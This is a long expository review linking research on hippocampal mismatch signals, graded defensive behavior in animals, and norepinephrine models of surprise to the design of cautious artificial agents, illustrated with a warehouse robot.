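Varga, Raykov and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge*, tested whether violating general expectations is enough to produce a hippocampal response. They scanned people's brains while showing them short films of everyday tasks, some with an odd step, such as putting flowers in a washing machine. In 36 people who had not seen the films before, the odd steps produced no more hippocampal activity than the ordinary ones, although the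 team had predicted that they would. In another 33 people, who had already watched the ordinary versions, the hippocampus responded more to the odd steps. In the last 30, who had already watched the odd versions, it responded more to the ordinary steps, such as putting clothes in the machine.

The human hippocampus thus seems to check events against memories of particular occasions. Violations of general knowledge engaged other regions, including networks that handle meaning and attention. An artificial agent may need to check events against both specific memories and general knowledge. With a general model of warehouses, it would flag a pallet hanging from the ceiling, but it would need to remember a particular aisle to notice that someone had moved a pallet there since yesterday.

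### Is CA1 really a comparator?

*The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* (Cheng, 2013) disputes the division of labor on which the hypothesis depends. If CA3 supplies up-to-date predictions, it should store new experiences quickly. Yet mice with impaired plasticity in CA3 can still learn some things in a single trial. After one training session in a place where they received a shock, such mice remembered the place poorly three hours later but as well as normal mice a day later. In some studies, CA1 cells changed their firing while animals learned a new goal in a familiar place, but CA3 cells hardly changed theirs.

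Cheng proposes that CA3 produces pre-existing sequences of activity, to which the brain attaches new experiences. In this account, CA1 performs pattern completion, which means restoring a full memory from a partial or distorted version. This is a serious objection to calling CA1 a comparator, but it doesn't contradict the recordings. Cells that restore memories might well fire differently when sensory input doesn't match what CA3 has recalled, even if detecting mismatches isn't their main function. The human imaging doesn't single out CA1 either, since Varga and colleagues found the same effect throughout the hippocampus.

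Experiments that disturb the hippocampus come closer to showing what its signals do. In *Hippocampus shapes cortical sensory output and novelty coding*, Butola, Hernández Frausto and colleagues (2023) traced a direct connection from CA1 back to the layers of the entorhinal cortex that feed the hippocampus. They used light to silence this connection while mice explored one familiar object and one new one. Control mice spent an average of 37.9 seconds with the new object and 26.5 with the familiar one, while mice with the silenced connection spent 15.0 seconds with the new object and 20.5 with the familiar one. When the researchers moved one of two familiar objects, control mice spent 37.6 seconds with the moved object and mice with the silenced connection spent 20.5. Silencing the connection did not affect the mice's memory for the location of an escape hole.

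Butola and colleagues conclude that the silenced mice had trouble detecting novelty. That fits the results with the moved object, where the mice had no reliable preference for either location. It fits the results with the new object less well, because mice that could not tell two objects apart should spend about equal time with each, and these mice favored the familiar one. They may have noticed the new object and kept away from it.

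Taylor, Renström and colleagues (2025), in *Too Little and Too Much*, found a similar separation between recognizing a new object and exploring it. They tested 13 rats under each of three infusions: a drug that quiets the dorsal hippocampus, a drug that makes it overactive, and saline. Each drug reduced the time the rats spent with a new object but did not significantly change the time they spent with a familiar one. Rats on the second drug still clearly preferred the new object, and rats on the first tended to, so recognition had not disappeared. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the new object may have seemed less striking, or that a false memory made it seem less new. They also consider a loss of precision, which would make it harder to compare two similar things but would not impair the easier task of noticing an object in an empty arena.

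### Does a mismatch make an animal cautious?

In these two experiments, animals without the mismatch signal explored new objects less. If the signal produced caution, they should have approached the objects more boldly. Yeates and colleagues' rats, by contrast, lost some of their caution but stayed interested in novelty, so noticing novelty and hesitating over it probably depend on partly separate pathways.

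Most known effects of the signal involve exploration and learning. Lisman and Grace trace a route from CA1 through the subiculum and two further relays to the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of dopamine cells in the midbrain. When rats entered part of their cage that a barrier had closed off, dopamine surged in the nucleus accumbens, one of this area's targets. Blocking nerve activity in the ventral subiculum nearly eliminated the surge. Dopamine also returns to the hippocampus, where it helps new memories last. Weak electrical stimulation produced no lasting change in CA1 connections when a rat was in a familiar cage, but it did produce one after the rat had moved to a new cage, unless the researchers first blocked a type of dopamine receptor.

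Lisman and Grace also cite experiments in which stimulating the hippocampal region made animals explore much as novelty does, which is direct evidence against the idea that mismatch simply leads to avoidance. But dopamine does not have one fixed effect on approach. In the tail of the striatum, it kept Kamath and colleagues' mice away from the toy block.

Gross reports that in a separate behavioral experiment by Kumaran and Maguire, people reacted markedly more slowly when the swapped object appeared. This is some evidence that they may have briefly halted, but they might equally have needed the extra time to make sense of what they saw.

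Valenti, Mikus and Klausberger (2018), in *The cognitive nuances of surprising events*, recorded CA1 cells and behavior in the same mice as they ran on a floating ball through a familiar virtual corridor. A virtual curtain hid the second half, where the researchers replaced the patterns on the walls. About 71 percent of CA1's principal cells, the ones that send signals onward, changed their firing rate. The mice slowed down in the altered half, and the average time per run rose from 20.6 to 32.6 seconds. They spent the extra time exploring, going back and forth before collecting their reward and approaching the walls with the new patterns more often. This behavior resembles the information gathering in novelty-induced caution more than it resembles avoidance, but the experiment cannot show whether the CA1 activity caused the behavior.

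Mismatch is more strongly connected to abandoning an action that no longer works. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation* reports that mice need ventral CA1 to change their choices after the rewarded side of a maze switches. Its recordings link this region to errors in which a mouse returns to a location that used to be correct. In Numan's theory, the comparator plays the same role by sending an error signal to the prefrontal cortex so that the animal can form a new plan. When the comparator fails, the animal keeps repeating the old action.

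One of Numan's examples helps separate a failure to notice an error from a failure to stop. Rats and cats with damage to the hippocampus or its connections respond too early in a task that rewards waiting, but they wait normally if a signal marks the end of the interval. They seem able to stop, but without the signal they do not notice that they have responded too soon.

### A surprise detector has no direction

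Pleasant surprises also change firing in CA1. When Valenti and colleagues gave their mice an unexpectedly sweet syrup instead of the usual weak sugar water, about 66 percent of principal cells changed their firing rate, close to the figure for the altered walls. Only about a tenth of the cells responded in the same direction to the walls, a new smell and the syrup, so the cells as a group might carry information about the kind of surprise. None of the three was dangerous, so the experiment cannot show whether this activity distinguishes threats from rewards.

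A mismatch signal doesn't determine whether an agent should approach or withdraw, so an engineer has to specify that separately. Designers already use prediction error both to encourage exploration and to trigger safety interventions. A sensible compromise is to have a mismatch trigger a response that is useful in either case and easy to reverse, such as slowing down and taking another look, and to let a separate estimate of harm decide between approach and withdrawal. For the rat at the tunnel, a mismatch would prompt the sniff, and what the rat smelled would set the strength of its avoidance. If taking a closer look could itself do damage, an agent would need the harm estimate before it moved.

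The agent must also learn from the mismatch. In healthy people, the hippocampal response to pictures of fearful faces declines as the pictures repeat. In people with schizophrenia, it stays about level or rises slightly, as Kätzel, Wolff and colleagues (2020) describe in *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia*. They suspect that an overactive hippocampus drives too much dopamine release, which makes unimportant things seem significant, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet established this causal link in humans. A robot with the equivalent fault would flag the moved pallet but never update its record of the aisle, so it would stop at the same pallet every morning.

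## Staged threats: defensive behavior graded by how near the danger is

A rat behaves very differently when it suspects a cat is nearby, when it has just seen one, and when the cat has caught it. In 1988, the psychologists Fanselow and Lester explained these differences with a single variable, predatory imminence, which is how close the animal judges it is to being caught. Their theory, the predatory imminence continuum, includes the estimate of harm that a mismatch signal lacks. This estimate determines which set of defensive behaviors the animal uses.

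*Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* describes an older scheme that ordered defenses by physical distance. In this scheme, prey freeze when a predator is far away, flee as it comes closer and struggle if it catches them. Fanselow and Lester added time and probability to distance. The Fanselow Lab's web page *Predatory Imminence Continuum* calls the combination psychological distance, which also depends on the predator. For example, a gazelle flees from a lion sooner than from a hyena.

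### Three modes of defense

The theory divides the continuum into three modes. "Circa-strike" means around the time of the predator's strike.

| Mode | Trigger | Typical behavior in rodents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | Leaving safety for a place where a predator might be | Cautious exploration, stretched postures, fewer and larger meals | Avoid meeting a predator |
| Post-encounter | Detecting a predator or a signal of one | Freezing, often in a corner or beside an object | Avoid detection and attack |
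| Circa-strike | Contact with a predator, or contact about to happen | Running, jumping, struggling, screaming | Survive the contact |

A response that works in one mode can be fatal in another. Freezing protects a rat that has seen a cat because movement attracts a predator's attention and often triggers its attack, as *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* explains. Even cautious exploring could therefore draw an attack. Freezing no longer helps once the cat has caught the rat. A rat that ran whenever it suspected a cat was near would draw attention to itself and get little to eat.

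The animal therefore has to switch quickly between freezing and escape. The Fanselow Lab attributes this switching to inhibition between the brain structures that control the two behaviors.

### Where novelty fits

An unfamiliar place with no predator in sight mostly produces pre-encounter behavior, such as the stretched posture of the mouse at the toy block. According to *Ethological Evaluation of the Effects of Social Defeat Stress in Mice*, mice often adopt this posture when they are unsure whether there is a threat or where it is. Wild animals also become more watchful when they have less information. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* reports that pied babblers, a species of bird, start guard duty sooner and stay on it longer in tall grass, and that wallabies are more vigilant in strong wind.

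The evidence for fewer, larger meals comes from rare shocks rather than novelty. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes a method in which a rat has to work to start each meal, for example by pressing a lever 50 times. It then gets food for every further press until it stops pressing for a set time. Because each new meal requires this initial work again, a rat can spend less time in the dangerous area by eating more at each visit.

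Novelty can also trigger the most extreme mode. Trott, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*, gave eight mice ten shocks over two days without any sound. When these mice later heard white noise for the first time, they burst into movement. Eight mice that had never received a shock reacted much less to the same new noise. Another eight, which had heard the noise before every shock, froze more than the mice that found it new, but their bursts of movement were weaker.

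Trott and colleagues conclude that a frightened mouse freezes until something changes suddenly, and then tries to flee. A designer therefore can't assign one response to each degree of novelty, because the right response to an unfamiliar sound also depends on the agent's estimate of danger before the sound.

### Mice tested in all three modes

Most experiments examine only one mode. In *Anxiety, fear, panic*, Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022) studied the same 16 mice in all three. On the first day, half the mice received ten footshocks over an hour, and the other half spent the hour in the same kind of chamber without shocks. Over the next four days, the researchers tested both groups, moving from the least to the most imminent threat.

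The pre-encounter test lasted 12 minutes in a new arena, with a bright light at one end for the middle four minutes. The shocked mice moved more slowly than the others, but only during the second minute. The researchers also used distance from the light as a measure of caution, but the shocked mice did not stay farther away than the others.

For the post-encounter test, every mouse received one shock in a new chamber and returned there the next day. The mice with a history of shocks froze more than the others when they returned, but not before the single shock, so they had not mistaken the new chamber for the old one.

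On the last day, the mice heard 16 bursts of white noise in the original chamber. The shocked mice froze between bursts and suddenly started moving when the noise began, while the others hardly reacted. One measure compared each mouse's peak movement during the noise with its peak just before, which exaggerates the reaction of a mouse that had frozen. But the shocked mice also reached higher speeds than the others, with peaks averaging about 15 centimeters per second in the first four bursts. The number of fast dashes did not differ between the groups.

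The experiment provides good evidence for stronger freezing, reasonable evidence for stronger bursts of escape, and weak evidence for greater caution in a new place. It also used a different test for each mode, so some of the differences in behavior may come from the tests themselves.

### Rats running past a robot

Researchers can observe both caution and escape by placing a robot beside a feeding track. In one set of experiments, each of 14 hungry rats ran back and forth between a nest and a feeder about a meter away. A Lego robot stood near the feeder, shaped like a scorpion for the first six rats and a cobra for the other eight. During attack sessions, the robot did not attack for the first 15 laps. After that, it sometimes screeched and lunged when a rat heading for the feeder crossed an unmarked line. This happened on about one crossing in five for the first group and one in 25 for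 the second.

The rats often paused for a second or more on the way to the feeder, then either turned back or went on. When the robot attacked, they often ran straight home. These retreats were faster than ordinary trips back to the nest, whereas rats that turned back after a pause returned more slowly than usual. The researchers counted a return as a retreat only if it began within two seconds of an attack, which partly explains the difference in timing but not the difference in speed.

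Turning back also changed with experience, becoming rarer when the attacks stopped. But the share of attacks that led to a retreat stayed about the same from session to session, as it would if retreat were a fixed reaction.

The six rats in the first group had two days with the robot before it attacked, which provides a small test of novelty. They paused and then continued more often as soon as the robot appeared, but they turned back more often only after the attacks began. Novelty seems to have been enough to make them hesitate, but not to make them give up more trips. The second group had no such introduction and already paused often before the robot arrived.

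The researchers also recorded from the dorsal hippocampus, where many cells fire when a rat is in a particular place. They could estimate from the firing which place the cells were representing, even when the rat was somewhere else. During pauses, the cells represented the area of the attacks more strongly if the rat then turned back than if it went on. There was weaker evidence of the same difference as the rats left the nest, before they had paused. The cells continued to represent the site of the attack as the rat retreated from it.

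These recordings suggest that a pause is part of an ongoing decision, and that its outcome depends on which possibility dominates. They can't show that the hippocampal activity caused the rats to turn back, because the researchers didn't alter that activity.

### Worms and people

The continuum also describes the behavior of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny bacteria-eating worm with no hippocampus. In *Interdependence between SEB-3 receptor and NLP-49 peptides*, Quach, Hughes and Chalasani (2025) put one of these worms in an arena 9.5 millimeters across with four predatory worms, which tend to guard patches of bacteria and bite intruders. Adult prey can survive hours of biting, so they have time to learn.

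In the first hour, worms with predators left the food more often and stayed away longer than worms without them. Over six hours, more of the worms with predators fed with only their mouths at the edge of the food and their bodies stretched outside it, ready to withdraw. Quach and colleagues classify leaving the food after a bite as circa-strike behavior and stretched feeding as post-encounter behavior.

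In the test of the pre-encounter mode, worms were moved to a new patch without predators. Worms that had spent four hours in an arena where a predator could block the exit took longer to enter the new patch and explored less of it. They moved at normal speed, so injuries did not explain the delay. Their exploration returned to normal after six hours in a safe patch.

The worms' caution depended on what had happened to them in the old patch, but the mice with the toy block were cautious even though no one had harmed them in the arena. Pre-encounter behavior can come from caution learned in one place and carried into new ones, or from unfamiliarity itself. An experiment needs animals that have never been harmed to distinguish the two.

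Researchers can't put human volunteers in real danger. In *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* (Maithani and Asthana, 2026), 39 people explored a virtual street on a screen and chose between fighting and fleeing when an attacker appeared. Most chose to fight, whether the attacker was near or far and whether or not they had a way out. Maithani and Asthana suspect that this was because losing had no consequences. Tests of an artificial agent could have the same problem if the agent can distinguish a simulation from real use.

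### Approaching danger or leaving it

In 2004, McNaughton and Corr proposed a theory of defense with two dimensions. *Defensive distance* is how near the danger seems to the animal, on a scale that differs between individuals. *Defensive direction* is whether the animal must approach the danger, which engages the behavioral inhibition system, or can leave it, which engages the fight-flight-freeze system. Direction distinguishes a rat that has to pass a cat to reach food from a rat at the same distance that can walk away.

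The neuroscientist Frederico Graeff had earlier proposed that anxiety is a response to more distant danger than fear is, and he counted an uncertain predator as more distant than a visible one. McNaughton objects that anti-anxiety drugs affect anxious behavior at every defensive distance but do not affect fear. If anxiety and fear differed only in distance, the drugs' effect should depend on how far away the danger seemed.

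The robot experiment does not separate the danger's distance from the rat's direction of movement. A rat heading to the feeder had to approach an uncertain danger, while a rat that the robot had just attacked could leave an immediate one. Either difference could explain why the first rat paused and the second ran.

*Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality* describes the human evidence on defensive direction as mixed and says the best support comes from studies of facial expressions. The paper's own task separates the two directions more clearly. A player controls a dot that flees along a runway from another dot, which can deliver an electric shock. Some trials involve only the pursuit, and others involve a conflict between goals.

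Whether the animal can escape also matters. *The ecology of human fear* links flight to situations the animal can control and immobility to those it can't. *Differentiating anxiety from fear* associates freezing with a threat that is close and inescapable, whereas Fanselow and Lester associate it with detecting a predator that may still be some way off. Distance alone is therefore not enough to predict when an animal will freeze.

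### Are the modes separate, and are they emotions?

If the modes are discrete, several behaviors should change together at some level of danger. The foraging experiments offer a hint of this. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* reports that rats eat less overall at about the same chance of shock that makes them freeze.

Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, trained seven mice with two tones in a row, followed by a shock. The mice froze more during the first tone and fled more during the second. When the researchers reversed the tones, the mice again fled more during the one closer to the shock, so the response did not depend on a particular sound. Across 34 mice, the share freezing fell gradually after an early rise, while the share fleeing grew.

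This gradual change seems to be evidence against discrete modes, but it could result from averaging across mice. If each mouse switched abruptly from freezing to flight at a slightly different moment, the group average would still change smoothly.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the switch. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the approaching shock, while Trott and colleagues attribute it mainly to a sudden change in stimulus when the mouse is already afraid. The second tone was familiar by the end of training, so novelty can't fully explain the flight it produced. But in Trott's experiments, noise that had never preceded a shock also produced flight, so closeness to a learned danger can't fully explain the switch either. Other researchers have proposed that freezing and darting are competing responses to the same level of threat.

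Researchers also disagree about what to call these modes. Perusini and Fanselow (2015), in *Neurobehavioral perspectives on the distinction between fear and anxiety*, argue that two emotions deserve different names only if they have different causes and produce different behavior, ideally through different brain circuits. They find that most theories use the same behaviors as evidence of both fear and anxiety. They match pre-encounter defense to anxiety, post-encounter defense to fear and circa-strike defense to panic.

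A rat that creeps toward food despite seeing a cat is anxious by McNaughton's definition, because it is approaching danger, but should be afraid by Perusini and Fanselow's, because it has detected a predator. Fanselow Lab also describes the modes as low, moderate and extremely high levels of fear, which suggests one emotion that varies in strength. *Refocusing neuroscience* would replace such categories with the study of which circuits support which behaviors. A designer can also avoid labeling emotions, since an agent needs a trigger and a response for each mode but not an emotion.

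### A graded response for a warehouse robot

Suppose a designer wants a warehouse robot to avoid hitting people. Let h be the robot's estimate of the chance that it will hit someone in the next ten seconds if it continues with its task. A simple version multiplies the chance that a person is nearby by the chance that their paths will cross:

$$h = P(\text{person nearby}) \times P(\text{paths cross} \mid \text{person nearby})$$

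The table turns the continuum into rules for this robot. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

| Level | h on entry | Permitted actions | Evidence needed to move up | Evidence needed to move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Below 0.1% | Any assigned task at full speed | h reaches 0.1% | None |
| Pre-encounter | 0.1% to 2% | Half speed, extra scans, fewer trips | h reaches 2% | A full scan finds nobody and h falls below 0.05% |
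| Post-encounter | 2% to 20% | Stop, keep sensing, sound a warning | h reaches 20% | Two sensors agree that the person has left and h falls below 1% |
| Circa-strike | 20% or more | Brake hard, or steer into space known to be empty | None | A person inspects the robot and releases it |

In a quiet aisle, the robot might estimate a 5 percent chance that someone is nearby and a 10 percent chance that their paths would cross if so. The product, h, is 0.5 percent, and the robot slows down. If its camera detects a person, the chance that someone is nearby rises to 100 percent, h rises to 10 percent, and the robot stops. If the person steps toward the robot's path before it has stopped, the chance that their paths will cross might rise to 60 percent, and the robot brakes hard.

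The robot needs stronger evidence to become less cautious than to become more cautious. If h kept moving between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, a single threshold at 2 percent would make the robot stop and start repeatedly. With a lower threshold for resuming, it would stop once and wait until the danger had clearly passed.

The list of permitted actions also shrinks as harm gets closer, much as threat restricts an animal to a few innate defenses. Engineers can test a short list thoroughly in advance. A robot about to hit someone should move as predictably as possible, so engineers should not copy the animal's last defense, the unpredictable jumps that help a mouse escape from a predator.

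The designer would have to add defensive direction separately. If another aisle leads to the same shelf, the robot can leave. It needs to approach gradually only if its task requires it to pass the person.

All of this assumes that the kind of harm is known. If the robot comes across a puddle of unknown liquid, it can estimate when its wheels will reach the puddle but not whether that would hurt anyone, so the formula for h does not apply. Evolution has given animals a default for such cases, which is to treat an unfamiliar place as one where a predator might be. A designer could similarly assign unknown objects to the pre-encounter level by default, but would have to choose that level without an estimate of h to justify it.

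## Models and tests of surprise: norepinephrine and the resetting of behavior

The warehouse robot estimates harm from its world model's predictions about people and aisles. If the staff rearrange the shelves overnight, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the robot has no reason to slow down until its predictions start to fail. A hippocampal mismatch signal marks only a single failed prediction, which does not prove that the model is out of date, because good models also make mistakes. The robot has to decide whether its latest mistakes are the usual kind or a sign that something has changed.

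Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, proposed that the brain makes this decision with two chemical messengers. In their theory, acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty, the known unreliability within a situation the animal understands. Norepinephrine, also called noradrenaline, tracks unexpected uncertainty, the evidence that the situation has changed and the animal's model of it no longer holds. For someone who checks the weather forecast every morning, the usual rate of wrong forecasts is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly get much worse, that is unexpected uncertainty, and the person should perhaps look at the clouds instead.

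The cortex gets its norepinephrine from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Yu and Dayan cite recordings in which these cells respond strongly to novelty and to changes in what predicts a reward, so they may play a part in novelty-induced caution.

### A rule for giving up on a model

Yu and Dayan worked out their theory for an imaginary task. A person sees several colored arrows, each pointing left or right at random, and then a light comes on on one side. Only one color predicts the side better than chance. The experimenter can change which color is useful, and how reliable it is, without warning.

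An ideal learner would keep track of every combination of color and reliability, which quickly becomes too much to compute. The simplified learner in the model assumes that one color is the right one. The acetylcholine level (ACh) represents the estimated chance that the arrow of that color points the wrong way. The norepinephrine level (NE) represents the learner's doubt that it has the right color.

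When the arrow turns out to be wrong, the learner compares two explanations. If the color is still the useful one, the chance of a wrong arrow is ACh. If another color has taken over, the old arrow is right only by luck and will be wrong half the time. Change is the better explanation when

$$0.5 \times NE > ACh \times (1 - NE)$$

which rearranges to the rule in the paper:

$$NE > \frac{ACh}{0.5 + ACh}$$

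NE here is the learner's doubt about the arrow before the latest mistake. The less reliable the learner believes the arrow is, the more doubt it needs before giving up on it. The threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, for an arrow it believes is right 90 percent of the time, and 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent, for one it believes is right 60 percent of the time.

### Three wrong predictions in a row

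Suppose the arrow has just been wrong three times in a row. If it is still right 90 percent of the time, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If the situation has changed and the arrow is now right only half the time, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, which is 125 times as high. For the arrow that is normally right 60 percent of the time, the chance of three misses without a change is 6.4 percent, so a change makes them only about twice as likely.

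How far this should move the learner depends on how much doubt it had to begin with. The table assumes 1 percent.

| Misses in a row | Doubt about the 90% arrow | Doubt about the 60% arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 1.9% |

With the 90 percent arrow, doubt before the third miss is about 20 percent, above the 17 percent threshold, so the learner abandons the color at the third miss. With the 60 percent arrow, the learner would need 21 misses in a row to abandon the color.

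A real change seldom produces an unbroken run of misses, because a useless arrow is still right half the time. Given these lucky hits, the evidence takes on average about 9 trials to outweigh the initial doubt that anything changed if the arrow had been 90 percent reliable, and about 225 if it had been 60 percent reliable. A real change can therefore go undetected for a long time in a noisy setting.

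These figures assume that the learner's estimate of the arrow's reliability stays fixed. In the full model, each miss also lowers that estimate. A learner that has followed an arrow that is right 90 percent of the time for 20 trials would cut its estimate to about 86 percent after one miss, so the next miss would be weaker evidence of a change. In the model, a very high estimated error rate can also trigger a change without norepinephrine, an assumption that Yu and Dayan say still needs testing.

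### Too little of either messenger

Yu and Dayan ran the learner through 600 trials in which the useful color changed twice. The intact learner detected both changes, with an occasional false alarm. Halving norepinephrine made it detect the first change late and miss the second. Its acetylcholine level rose gradually instead, because it treated the failures as noise. Halving acetylcholine made it treat ordinary misses as changes and repeatedly abandon good colors. Halving both impaired the learner less than halving either alone, because the rule compares the two.

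Some animal results fit Yu and Dayan's theory. A drug that lowers norepinephrine can ease the learning problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system. Rats given a drug that raises norepinephrine were quicker to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze. But the second result is weak support, because it was among the findings that led to the theory.

They also admit that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred. A forecaster who has lived through several El Niños can build a model that includes them, and the next one is then no longer unexpected. A bigger problem for novelty is that the acetylcholine signal combines ignorance, which shrinks with experience, and randomness, which doesn't. The signal therefore doesn't separate an agent's ignorance of a new place from the randomness of a familiar but noisy one.

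### Interrupts, resets and exploration

Locus coeruleus cells have a background firing rate that drifts over minutes, and they also fire in short bursts. The 2005 model covers only the background rate. The bursts are a problem for the model because they also occur when nothing about the task has changed. In one experiment, monkeys had to release a bar when they saw a rare target and ignore a common distractor. The cells fired in bursts in response to the target even though the monkeys knew the task thoroughly.

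Dayan and Yu propose in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* that a burst marks an unexpected change within the task rather than a change of task. They compare it to a computer interrupt, which suspends the running program so that another can deal with an event. In their model, the size of the signal is the current probability of a target divided by its usual probability. If targets appear on 20 percent of trials and the monkey acts once it is 95 percent sure, the signal peaks at 0.95/0.2, or 4.75 times its baseline. If half the trials had targets, the peak would be 1.9 times baseline. Real bursts also weaken as targets become more common, though nobody has shown that they weaken in proportion. Rarity alone is not enough to cause a burst, since rare distractors produce none, and neither do targets that require no action.

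Bouret and Sara (2005), in *Network reset*, start from crustaceans, in which chemical messengers can abruptly interrupt a network of nerve cells and reorganize the same cells into a different network that produces different behavior. Bouret and Sara suggest that bursts from the locus coeruleus do something similar in mammals when an animal shifts from one way of handling a situation to another. Their account describes the burst's effect on its targets and doesn't require the animal to calculate how likely a change is.

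The adaptive-gain account puts more weight on rewards. Gain is how strongly a nerve cell responds to a given input. In *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005) distinguish two modes of firing in the locus coeruleus. Moderate background firing with bursts at relevant moments helps an animal exploit a known reward, while high background firing with few bursts makes it explore alternatives. They propose that two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortices, monitor how rewarding the current task is and set the mode accordingly.

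The three accounts often make the same predictions, but these should differ in the example of a mouse at a feeder. The table lists inferences from the accounts rather than published predictions.

| | Unexpected uncertainty | Adaptive gain | Network reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feeder runs down at its familiar rate | Little change, since the model still holds | Background firing rises as the payoff falls | A burst when the mouse turns to something else |
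| The feeder suddenly pays double | Norepinephrine rises | The mouse stays in the exploiting mode | A burst only if the mouse changes its approach |
| Effect on behavior | Faster learning from new outcomes | More trying of alternatives | A quick switch to another pattern of behavior |

Most experiments use reversals, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one. At a reversal, the animal's model fails, its payoff drops and it soon changes its behavior, so all three accounts predict a response. Reversals are therefore useful for testing whether norepinephrine matters, but poorly suited to distinguishing between the accounts.

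### Pupil size during reversals

Researchers can't easily record from the human locus coeruleus, so they often measure pupil size, which tends to follow its activity. In *How uncertain are you?*, Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány (2023) had people guess which hand a cartoon figure was hiding a stone in. The figure favored one hand and occasionally switched its preference. For 26 people, the stone was in the favored hand 75 percent of the time, and the switch came after a player had picked that hand eight times in a row. Another 37 people played one block of trials at 85 percent and one at 65 percent, with a 6 percent chance of a switch after each trial.

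At 85 percent, the players adjusted quickly after a switch, but at 65 percent they changed hands no more often after a switch than before it. The 60 percent arrow produces the same kind of failure to notice a switch.

The pupil results were less clear. Pupils widened more after a wrong guess than after a right one in every condition, but at 65 percent this difference appeared only two seconds after the result. Switches were followed by wider pupils only in the 75 percent condition. If noise alone explained this, the effect should have been clearest at 85 percent. Pajkossy and colleagues suspect that there were too few switches, and that some came before the players had worked out which hand was favored.

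They also used a model of each player's beliefs to separate two meanings of "unexpected uncertainty". One is the probability that the favored hand has changed, and the other is how unsure the player is about which hand is favored now. These can differ because, with only two hands, a player who is 95 percent sure of a switch is also 95 percent sure that the other hand is now favored. Each quantity predicted wider pupils even after the researchers controlled for the other. A designer should also distinguish them, because an agent that knows the rule has changed and knows the new rule has much less reason to hesitate.

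Pupil size can't show that norepinephrine caused any of this, because pupils also widen with mental effort and emotion. They follow acetylcholine activity too, so they can't cleanly separate the two messengers in Yu and Dayan's theory. Hassani and Womelsdorf (2023), in *Noradrenergic alpha-2a Receptor Stimulation Enhances Prediction Error Signaling in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, gave two monkeys guanfacine, a drug that stimulates one type of norepinephrine receptor. The monkeys usually needed about 16 trials to learn a reversed color rule. On the drug, they learned it 3.2 trials sooner, but their pupils were narrower.

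Hassani and Womelsdorf interpret the narrower pupils as a sign that the drug had reduced activity in the locus coeruleus. But the drug also acts directly on receptors in the regions that receive norepinephrine, so it could strengthen norepinephrine's effect there while reducing activity in the locus coeruleus. Pupil size is a single measure of the whole system, so it can't show these two effects separately.

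### Silencing the locus coeruleus in rats

Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024), in *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, intervened directly. They trained rats to find chocolate milk at the ends of three arms of an eight-armed maze, then moved the milk to three other arms and counted how many empty arms each rat entered before its first correct choice. Most errors were visits to the old locations, so a high count suggests the rat was perseverating, or repeating a choice that no longer worked.

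In five rats, the researchers used the artificial-receptor method to silence only the locus coeruleus cells that project to the anterior cingulate cortex. These rats perseverated more than controls. Another group, in which the researchers targeted the whole nucleus, perseverated less, mainly in the first two trials after the move. Neither treatment changed how quickly the rats learned the new locations.

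Yu and Dayan's model predicts the first result but not the second, because a learner with less norepinephrine should keep its old model for longer, whatever causes the shortage. Kabanova and colleagues suggest that different projections act on different circuits. If so, silencing the whole nucleus would remove several influences at once, some of which may oppose each other.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the opposite effects. In the cingulate group, the researchers found the receptor in only about 2 percent of locus coeruleus cells, although their staining may have missed some. Stimulating the cells had no detectable effect in either group. Shutting down the anterior cingulate cortex didn't slow relearning, which is odd if norepinephrine matters there. Eight rats that accidentally lost most of their locus coeruleus cells to the virus injections adapted more slowly than rats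 with the nucleus largely intact, so temporarily silencing about half the nucleus evidently doesn't have the same effect as losing most of it.

### Different signals in different parts of the nucleus

Anatomists already knew that cells near the top of the locus coeruleus project mostly to regions such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, while those near the bottom project mainly to the cerebellum and spinal cord (described in Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*). It was less clear whether the two groups send different signals.

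Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, recorded from 241 norepinephrine cells in 19 mice. After a go cue, each mouse could lick a left or right tube, and each tube's chance of giving water changed between blocks of trials. All but one of the cells fired faster just after the cue.

The cells differed in their other responses. Cells nearer the top of the nucleus tended to be more active when the mouse switched tubes, while cells nearer the bottom tended to be more active in the seconds before a cue that the mouse went on to ignore. The better the outcome was relative to what the mouse had reason to expect, the more the cells that project to the cortex fired. Recordings from their fibers in the frontal cortex of seven mice showed the same pattern. Other cells responded to a missing reward no matter how likely the reward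 had been.

These trends are gradual, without sharp boundaries between groups of cells. A cell's position explained only about 15 to 17 percent of the variation in its response to switching and to ignored cues. The recordings also can't show that the signals caused the mice to switch, and nothing in the task was dangerous or unfamiliar.

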